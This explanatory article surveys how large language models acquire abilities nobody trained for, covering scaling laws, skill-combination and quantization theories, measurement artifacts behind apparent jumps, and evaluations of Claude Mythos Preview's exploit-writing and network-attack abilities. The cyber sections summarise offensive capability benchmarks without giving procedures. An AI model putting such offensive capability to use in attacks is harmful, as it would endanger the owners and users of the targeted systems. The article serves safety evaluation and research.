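# Aligning AI systems whose capabilities emerge unexpectedly

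## What it means for a capability to be unexpected

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of examples to process and produce text. They power products such as ChatGPT and, with suitable software, can also write code, search the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers choose a broad training objective and supply data and computing power rather than programming each skill, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. These tests have repeatedly revealed abilities that no one planned. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023), a review of research, reports that the range of these abilities surprised even the models' developers.

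Developers train models to be aligned, meaning that what a model tends to do matches what its developers, users and society want of it. Unexpected capabilities matter for safety because developers can check this match only for abilities they know about, and a model may have others or gain them later.

### How developers build a model

Work on a model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes them slightly to raise the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months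 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers usually call the amount of calculation compute and count it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations.

The loss is the average error of the model's predictions. For each token the standard measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so that over a text of N tokens

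L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

If a model gave the right token a probability of one half, its error on that token is 0.69. If it gave the right token a probability of one in a hundred, the error is 4.6. The loss is the average of these errors, and it falls in a regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern, typically a power law such as L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, and the constants a and b come from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 per cent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites loss curves that follow such laws over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore estimate a large model's loss before training it.

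Nolfi observes that developers can extrapolate a model's overall prediction error and still not know which specific abilities it will have. This error, called the loss, is an average over all kinds of text, and the few tokens that depend on, say, correct arithmetic hardly affect it.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. In post-training, developers train it further on examples, feedback or rewards to shape its conduct and improve its skills. In mathematics and programming, for example, they reward the model for correct solutions, which software can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This complicates older discussions of "scale", which mostly referred to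 pre-training.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts it well, gives it the tools it needs and gets it to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they leave open whether a model is an agent at all. A disposition is what a model tends to do with its capabilities. A model that could write a convincing phishing email but declines when a user asks for one has the capability and a disposition not to use it.

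To test for a capability, an evaluator has to choose a set of tasks and a standard of success. This is easy for two-digit addition, where the tasks are pairs of numbers and the standard is the correct sum. The evaluator also has to choose the setting. Harding and Sharadin treat the software around the network, including the procedure that picks each output token, as background conditions of the test rather than part of the model. The same weights can pass in one setting and fail in another, and sometimes splitting the text into tokens differently is enough to improve the result.

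*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have not settled on this definition or any other. One could instead define a capability as a computation that exists somewhere inside the network, whether or not it is active on a given input. A failed test is similarly hard to interpret under either definition. The model may lack the capability, but it may also have misunderstood what the tester wanted or not have adopted that aim, or earlier safety training may have suppressed a skill it still has. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, often reveals abilities that a plain test missed, but it cannot rigorously establish that an ability is absent.

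Alignment concerns a system's dispositions. Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, so an aligned system can still fail through lack of skill. A misaligned model can also behave harmlessly in a test because it cannot do the harmful thing.

### Emergent abilities

Discussions of surprising capabilities often use the word "emergence", which comes from the study of complex systems. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity. The retrospective *Fifty years of 'More is different'* illustrates the idea with chemistry, which obeys the laws of physics but can't be inferred from a knowledge of physics. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in 2022. Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from him, writing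 that emergence occurs when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior".

Wei and colleagues narrowed the definition of emergence for language models, calling an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They measure size by training compute or the number of parameters. In most of their examples, a model counts as having the ability if it scores well above chance after reading a prompt with a few worked examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, successively larger versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Google's LaMDA models reached the same point only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The size at which an ability appears evidently depends on how a model was made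 as well as on the task, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the ability. Better training data, for example, may lower it.

Academic papers use their definition most, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The survey also describes a looser usage, in which "emergent" covers everything a model picks up implicitly while learning to predict text. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want a stricter definition. In complexity science, emergence involves new higher-level properties that a simpler description can capture, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking every molecule. By that standard, a jump in test scores is not enough evidence of emergence, and Berti and colleagues add that most of the emergent abilities in the literature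 have not been tested against it.

Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. An ability can meet this definition even if it could have been predicted from the smaller models or appeared gradually, although people usually also describe emergent abilities as unpredictable and abrupt.

### Four senses of "unexpected"

An ability may be unexpected because no one trained the model for it. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the example of GPT-3, which could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training in multiplication. The cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are a much more recent example. But whether a model was trained for an ability is a matter of degree. Training text contains many statements such as "two plus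 three is five", so a model that can add has had some relevant practice, even if its developers never set out to teach it arithmetic.

An ability may also be unexpected because no one forecast it. Word in Context is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When shown a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which kept the suspected design, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong about the obstacle. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that attempts to predict capabilities ahead of further scaling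 have had mixed results.

An ability can appear suddenly as models scale up. Arithmetic scores, for example, stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose steeply. Whether an ability looks sudden depends on which model sizes researchers tested and how they scored the answers, and some researchers attribute many of the jumps to the scoring.

Finally, a model may have an ability that no one discovers until after training, when someone finds the right prompt or tool. Wei and colleagues list several prompting methods from 2022 that improved the results of GPT-3, which was then two years old. One of them gets the model to reason through intermediate steps before it answers. CSET also says that simple techniques found long after a model's training can dramatically improve its performance on certain tasks.

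A capability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Factual recall is a by-product of next-token prediction, so in a sense no one trained for it, but Nolfi finds it unsurprising given how many facts the training text contains. Developers now deliberately train reasoning systems on mathematics, but a forecaster could easily have been wrong about when they would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in 2025, solving five of the six problems. A sudden jump in ability can also be predictable, just as water boils abruptly at a known temperature. Conversely, an ability may improve steadily from one model to the next and go unnoticed because no one has a test for it. Anwar and colleagues warn of undercounting in domains that lack benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions.

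Some abilities are unexpected in several ways at once. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, prompting for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A researcher who tried the method on a small model would reasonably have dropped it, and would have missed a skill that larger models already had.

### How developers align models today

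Developers shape a model's dispositions mostly in post-training. They have people write demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good answers, and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model trains to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Some developers have an AI model make some of the comparisons using a written list of principles, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Refusal training adds dangerous requests paired with answers that decline them. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, and many also test for dangerous abilities before release. Because any single measure can fail, they combine safeguards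 in training and deployment with monitoring after release, an approach that the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

These methods work well enough to turn base models into usable products. Nolfi credits fine-tuning, the further training of a base model, with large gains in instruction-following and marked reductions in some well-known biases, but stresses that it cannot guarantee appropriate behaviour in every situation. Even for abilities that developers know well, users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

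Unexpected abilities also limit how far evidence about a model's behavior applies. Developers choose demonstrations, comparisons and tests with certain abilities in mind, and they observe the model with the abilities it has at the time. Suppose that a model never produces working malware during its tests. It may have a stable disposition against helping with attacks, or it may not yet be able to write malware that works. In the second case, its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could. A later version with more training, or the same version with better tools, may gain the skill. Avoiding harm would then depend entirely on the model's disposition, which developers never tested when the model had the skill. Anwar and colleagues make the general point that an account of risk should rest on what a system is capable of, and not only on what it did when tested.

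Evidence that a model behaves well covers only the abilities it had, or that its developers knew it had, when they gathered that evidence. Behaviour need not get worse as abilities grow. Good conduct learned in one domain may carry over to another, though how often it does is an empirical question.

The four kinds of surprise weaken that evidence in different ways. If no one trained for an ability, the training data may contain no example of its proper use. If forecasts missed it, developers lack tests and safeguards when they need them. If it rose suddenly, trials on smaller models gave little warning. If it went undiscovered, the model has already passed its tests and may be in wide use before anyone learns what it can do. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall them.

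## How skills nobody trained for arise

At several points in its development, a model can acquire skills that no one set out to teach it. It learns some because predicting text well is hard without them, and others arise from combinations of skills it already has. Larger models acquire rarer skills, and further training, tools and longer thinking time extend what a base model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the offensive cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview to general improvements of this kind.

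### What predicting text demands

Pre-training teaches a model only to predict the next token, but the people who wrote the text were calculating, arguing and programming, and the model has to reproduce some of that work to predict the text well. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of continuing "2534 + 7261 =". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so learning to add is much more efficient than memorizing the answers. Similarly, a model needs to know some physics to predict a conversation between two physicists. Training favours any skill that lowers the loss, including skills nobody anticipated.

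*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) shows how a missing skill adds to a model's loss. Its example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but a reader who knows that demonstrations can turn violent is sure that it means the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two has an error of 0.69, while a person would have none. The question of who feared violence rarely appears in ordinary text, but the words that follow often depend on the answer, so a model that can't resolve pronouns will make worse predictions in many places.

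Some errors are unavoidable, because a writer could have continued in several ways. Arora and Goyal divide the expected loss into the entropy of language, which is this unavoidable part, and excess entropy, which better prediction could remove. They use a scaling law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The constant 1.61 estimates the entropy of language for those models, and the other two terms add up to the excess loss. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text, the formula gives a total loss of about 2.10. With ten times as much of both, the total is about 1.86. That is only 12 per cent lower, but the excess has halved, from 0.49 to 0.25. According to Arora and Goyal, the excess loss reflects a model's misunderstandings, so a small change in total loss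 can accompany a large change in what the model can do.

The connection between excess entropy and test scores is partly an assumption. The theory supposes that errors on suitable multiple-choice questions track the excess to within a factor of about 1.1. Nobody can measure the excess from the text alone, because that requires knowing how uncertain a human reader would be at each word.

### Combining skills

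A model may also succeed at a task because it can combine skills it learned separately. Arora and Goyal describe a graph that links each text in a large set of short texts to the skills needed to understand it, drawn from a large set of basic skills. They assume that an unknown process produces each text from a few randomly chosen skills. They define a model's competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that require all of those skills.

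A thousand skills form about 41 billion sets of four, and ten thousand skills form more than 400 trillion. A corpus that illustrated each of the 41 billion sets once, in passages of 60 tokens, would need about 2.5 trillion tokens for that alone, and ordinary text is far less systematic. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent on even a tenth of the combinations must handle many that were never in its training data. It must have generalized from the skills themselves and the combinations it did see.

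They also show that, under their assumptions, competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills. Their proof uses random graph theory, but a simpler calculation illustrates the result. If each skill fails independently with a small probability p, a task that needs k skills fails with probability of about kp. A tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess loss. If p also halves, the model can handle tasks that need twice as many skills at the same failure rate. The theory assumes the scaling law and does not explain how a network combines skills internally.

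Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They collected 101 language skills found on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. For each question, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic that illustrated every skill. One question on duelling required four skills, which were self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote as a duellist who was as sure of winning as of objects falling, and who would blame any defeat on uneven ground, but its answer was one sentence over the limit. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer questions with four skills.

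Most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. The test allows about 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. The researchers used the rarity of the skills and topics in web text to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers, and more than half of its correct six-skill answers, used a combination absent from its training data. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time.

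This is good evidence against the view that language models only repeat combinations they have seen, but the novelty figures are estimates because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data. Yu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as one of two automatic graders, though people checked samples of the grades. And placing rhetorical devices in a short text is very different from a practical task in which one wrong step ruins the result.

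Their results also showed that ordinary test scores can mislead. Several models that ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, and that this weakened their general skill with text.

Some skills also make others easier to learn. Chen and colleagues, whose work Yu and colleagues describe, call one skill a prerequisite of another if learning it reduces the training the other requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints, the copies saved during training, in which models learned component tasks before the composite tasks built from them. A developer who knows which component skills a model has therefore has some warning of what may follow. But there are far too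 many combinations to test, and skills that are harmless individually may be dangerous together.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation of why loss falls smoothly even if a model gains its skills one at a time. They suppose that knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and an efficiently trained model learns the most useful first. The researchers further suppose that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a randomly chosen piece of text with probability

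pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the simplest version, each prediction relies on exactly one quantum. The average loss on those predictions is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta has loss a on the text they cover and b on the rest, so its expected loss is

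Lₙ = a + (b − a) · Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ.

The sum runs over every quantum the model still lacks. For large n, an integral approximates it:

Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ k^−(α+1) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α.

The removable loss that remains is therefore

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1)),

which is proportional to n^−α. The loss follows a power law even though the model acquires every skill in a single step.

With α = 0.4, for example, about 32 per cent of the removable loss remains after ten quanta, 13 per cent after a hundred and 5 per cent after a thousand. Learning the hundredth quantum removes only about 0.05 per cent of the original removable loss, too little to notice on a graph of average loss, but the model goes from failure to success on the text that needs that quantum.

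Michaud and colleagues then relate n to the resources a developer controls. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α. If a model needs at least τ examples to learn a quantum, D training examples are enough to learn every quantum with D·pₖ ≥ τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta takes about 25 times as much data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues from the same theoretical model that repeating text doesn't help with rare quanta, because it creates no new examples of them. The benefit of a larger network therefore depends on how much distinct text the developer has.

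The researchers first tested the idea by training a small network on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three positions in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The positions differed between subtasks, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

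Evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. For some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but for most it fell at several. This fits the theory if most predictions depend on many quanta, but the theory is then harder to distinguish from one in which learning is gradual.

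"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for quanta, the discrete skills that it proposes models learn, in the smallest Pythia model. It grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the model's weights in training. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Ranked by size, the groups shrank with an exponent of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted −1.08, so the result is compatible with it but is not a strict test. The paper says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. A sharp drop in loss on a single token could also be noise, since there was only one training run at each model size.

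Later research supports parts of this picture and corrects others. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but questions how they depend on one another. It finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. An alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill clears the way for the next, seems closer to published results on this point, though it doesn't fully describe scaling either.

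Some philosophers doubt that a list of component skills could ever explain a model's abilities. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that these abilities arise, as weather does, from the interaction of many simple parts in a highly sensitive nonlinear system. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as starting again from new random weights. Such sensitivity may well prevent anyone from deriving a particular network's behaviour from its neurons. It matters less for the quantization model, which concerns averages, because average loss is regular from one training run to the next.

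If the quantization model is roughly right, a language model learns a skill once it is large enough and has seen enough examples that depend on that skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a skill by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. For most skills, no one has such an estimate. If a task needs several skills, the model can't do it until it has learned the rarest of them.

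### Skills added after pre-training

Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics rewards a model for correct results, rather than for matching what people wrote, as pre-training does. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. No person has to write those steps down or even know them. The model must sometimes succeed for this to work, so what it can learn at this stage depends on what it learned in pre-training. A habit that helps with many problems, such as checking intermediate results, can carry over to tasks outside the training set.

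Tools and extra time also give AI systems new skills, without any change to the model's weights. A model with a programming environment can run its code, read the error message and try again, instead of having to get the program right at the first attempt. A scaffold, the software that feeds a model its tasks and carries out its commands, can keep this cycle going for hours, so the system can finish work it could not finish before.

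Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements made after a model's initial training by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a web browser scores as well as a similar model trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser has a gain of five. They reviewed published results on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, generating training data and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques had gains above five, and some had gains above twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, whereas using five times the training compute would have added four times the original cost.

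These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and come from a review of other people's results. The gains also differed from task to task, so they can't simply be multiplied together. But Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people besides the original developer can add abilities to a model after its release, and that still applies.

More recent measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck, but the later checkpoint also finished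 a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not attribute the improvement to any particular change in training, but notes that later versions of the same model can change its estimates.

AISI also found that results on The Last Ones kept improving as it let models use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million. In its suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to estimate their limits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at least some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under this cap, but solved that task every time without it.

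### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model and restricted access to it because of its cyber abilities. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, some decades old. It could also write exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

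The improvement over earlier models was large, although its size depends on the test. In the following table, code execution means the model could run its own instructions on the target system, which is the usual goal of an exploit.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: bugs on which the model achieved full code execution | 21 of 41 | 0 for other models on the same test software |
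| ExploitGym: code execution through the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox's JavaScript engine: working exploits | 181 | 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 0 for earlier models |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, first checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83% | 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 |

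Academic groups led the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026), reports results from both tests. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both, and the researchers behind ExploitBench checked its results. One other model achieved code execution on 2 of the 41 ExploitBench bugs, but only with its own proprietary scaffold.

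These tests also left out some defences that real systems have. ExploitGym's standard setting turned off certain protections, and the Firefox test covered a single layer of the browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that almost every successful Firefox run relied on the same two bugs. When the testers removed those bugs, the model still did better than earlier models. However, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* (2026) notes that it generally made only partial progress. The simulated networks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

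Mythos Preview's advantage was modest on tests that gave credit for partial progress or required only a known flaw, but very large on tests that required a whole attack. One would expect this of a task that combines many skills. If a task has ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each 70 per cent of the time, it finishes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it finishes about 35 per cent.

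But compounding can't be the whole explanation. ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 separately checked capabilities, grouped into five tiers. All the models could reach or trigger the bugs, but only those from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the middle stages. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier that followed, so it seems to have been able to do something that the others mostly could not do at all.

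### What "not explicitly trained" means

Mythos Preview could have encountered software flaws in its training data even without explicit training in the subject, as GPT-3 could with arithmetic. According to the system card, the data included publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The public internet contains a lot of source code and many descriptions of past flaws and how people fixed them. Predicting such text well requires some understanding of how software fails.

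Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview to do related tasks well. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, attributes the model's cyber skills to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Finding out why a program crashes is part of ordinary programming, and an exploit is a program. The model's cyber skills are therefore less unexpected than skill in a subject that its training never touched would be.

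Simple recall does not explain the results either. Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were zero-days, which the software's developers did not know about, so the answers can't have been in its training data. The bugs in ExploitBench and ExploitGym were already public, so recall could explain more of those results. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. All 12 attacks were reported after the models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on every one. The most likely explanation is that it learned general methods from text and code and combined them in new cases, much as Arora and Goyal's theory would suggest.

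Only Anthropic can confirm what it trained the model to do, since outsiders cannot inspect the data or the reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic itself would find it harder to establish that better coding and reasoning produced the cyber skills. A direct test would compare Mythos Preview with an otherwise identical model that had less training in coding and reasoning, which would be enormously expensive. The system card reports that Anthropic's combined index of general capabilities also rose faster than before in the period leading up to this model. The slope increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend, and the error bars are large. Anthropic attributes the faster rise to specific advances by its human researchers. This is indirect evidence, but a general improvement of that size makes it more plausible that the cyber skills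 came with it.

### What earlier trends foretold

Models' cyber skills were already improving quickly. In mid-2025, the researcher Sean Peters measured them by how long a human would need for the tasks a model could complete. Peters (2025) reports in *extending cyber task horizons* that the best models succeeded half the time at tasks of about six minutes, and that this length had been doubling roughly every five months. The firm Lyptus Research later put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about three hours. According to Understanding AI, language models became useful for attacks in the autumn of 2025, and hackers have used them in real break-ins.

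AISI used the same kind of measure but required success 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months, and the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. By then, there was good reason to expect that new models would soon manage longer attacks with less help.

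The trend was a poor guide to how large the next improvement would be. A doubling time of 4.7 months implies growth of about a third over two months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend. A different company built GPT-5.5, so the jump wasn't peculiar to Anthropic's training. AISI does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also can't say exactly how far above the trend they are, because only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

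The trend also did not show which new ability would arrive. AISI fitted it to self-contained tasks and left out its network simulations, so the trend could not be used to date the first complete attack on The Last Ones. It also did not distinguish finding a flaw from exploiting one. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing exploits on its own was close to zero. A forecast based only on complete exploits would have had almost no data to extrapolate from.

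The intermediate stages of ExploitBench might have given more warning, since Opus 4.6 was already making progress on them. But Cheng and colleagues write that no public test of exploit development was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only in the following weeks.

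## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real

The best-known evidence for sudden jumps dates from 2022 and comes from models that are now obsolete. Wei and colleagues collected results in which GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, and scores on Word in Context stayed at chance until PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. The same pattern appeared on MMLU, a broader test with multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better.

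Wei and colleagues' graphs had few points. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and the next largest had 62 billion, so the Word in Context results can't show whether scores would have risen abruptly or gradually between those sizes. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the models themselves changed suddenly or only their scores did.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match test gives a point only if every token of an answer is right. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. For an answer of L tokens,

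accuracy ≈ p^L.

If an answer has 50 tokens and all of them must be right, a model that gets 90 per cent of tokens right gets only 0.5 per cent of answers right. At 95 per cent per token it gets 8 per cent of answers right, and at 99 per cent it gets 60 per cent. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls steadily, from 5 to 2.5 to 0.5.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 50 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 50 |
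|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token follows a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, so

p = exp(−(N/c)^α) and accuracy ≈ exp(−L · (N/c)^α).

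Under this formula, each halving of the loss replaces the accuracy with its square root. A model with an accuracy of 0.0025 per cent would improve to 0.5 per cent, then to 7, 27 and 52 per cent. Each halving requires increasing the model's size by the same factor, so these points are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis that such graphs normally use. The accuracy curve looks flat and then rises sharply, even though the loss follows the same simple law throughout.

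The tokens of an answer are not independent. In arithmetic, for example, a mistake in carrying affects the next digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this, but find that treating the tokens as independent reproduces the shape of the published curves.

Small tests make gradual improvement look more sudden. If a model's true accuracy is 0.5 per cent, it has a 61 per cent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. A researcher would probably conclude that the model lacks the ability altogether.

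Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. A model usually scores one point if it gives the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise. A model that gives the right option 24 per cent and a wrong one 26 per cent gets nothing, while a slightly better model with the figures reversed gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with scale and the test records only whether it has passed a threshold. A whole benchmark will jump only if many of its questions pass their thresholds at about the same scale, and if they pass at very different scales, the average will rise gradually.

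### Testing the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

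They also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 language tasks. Possible jumps appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent appeared under one of two methods, exact match or the multiple-choice score. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice score, but not when the researchers scored the same tasks by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

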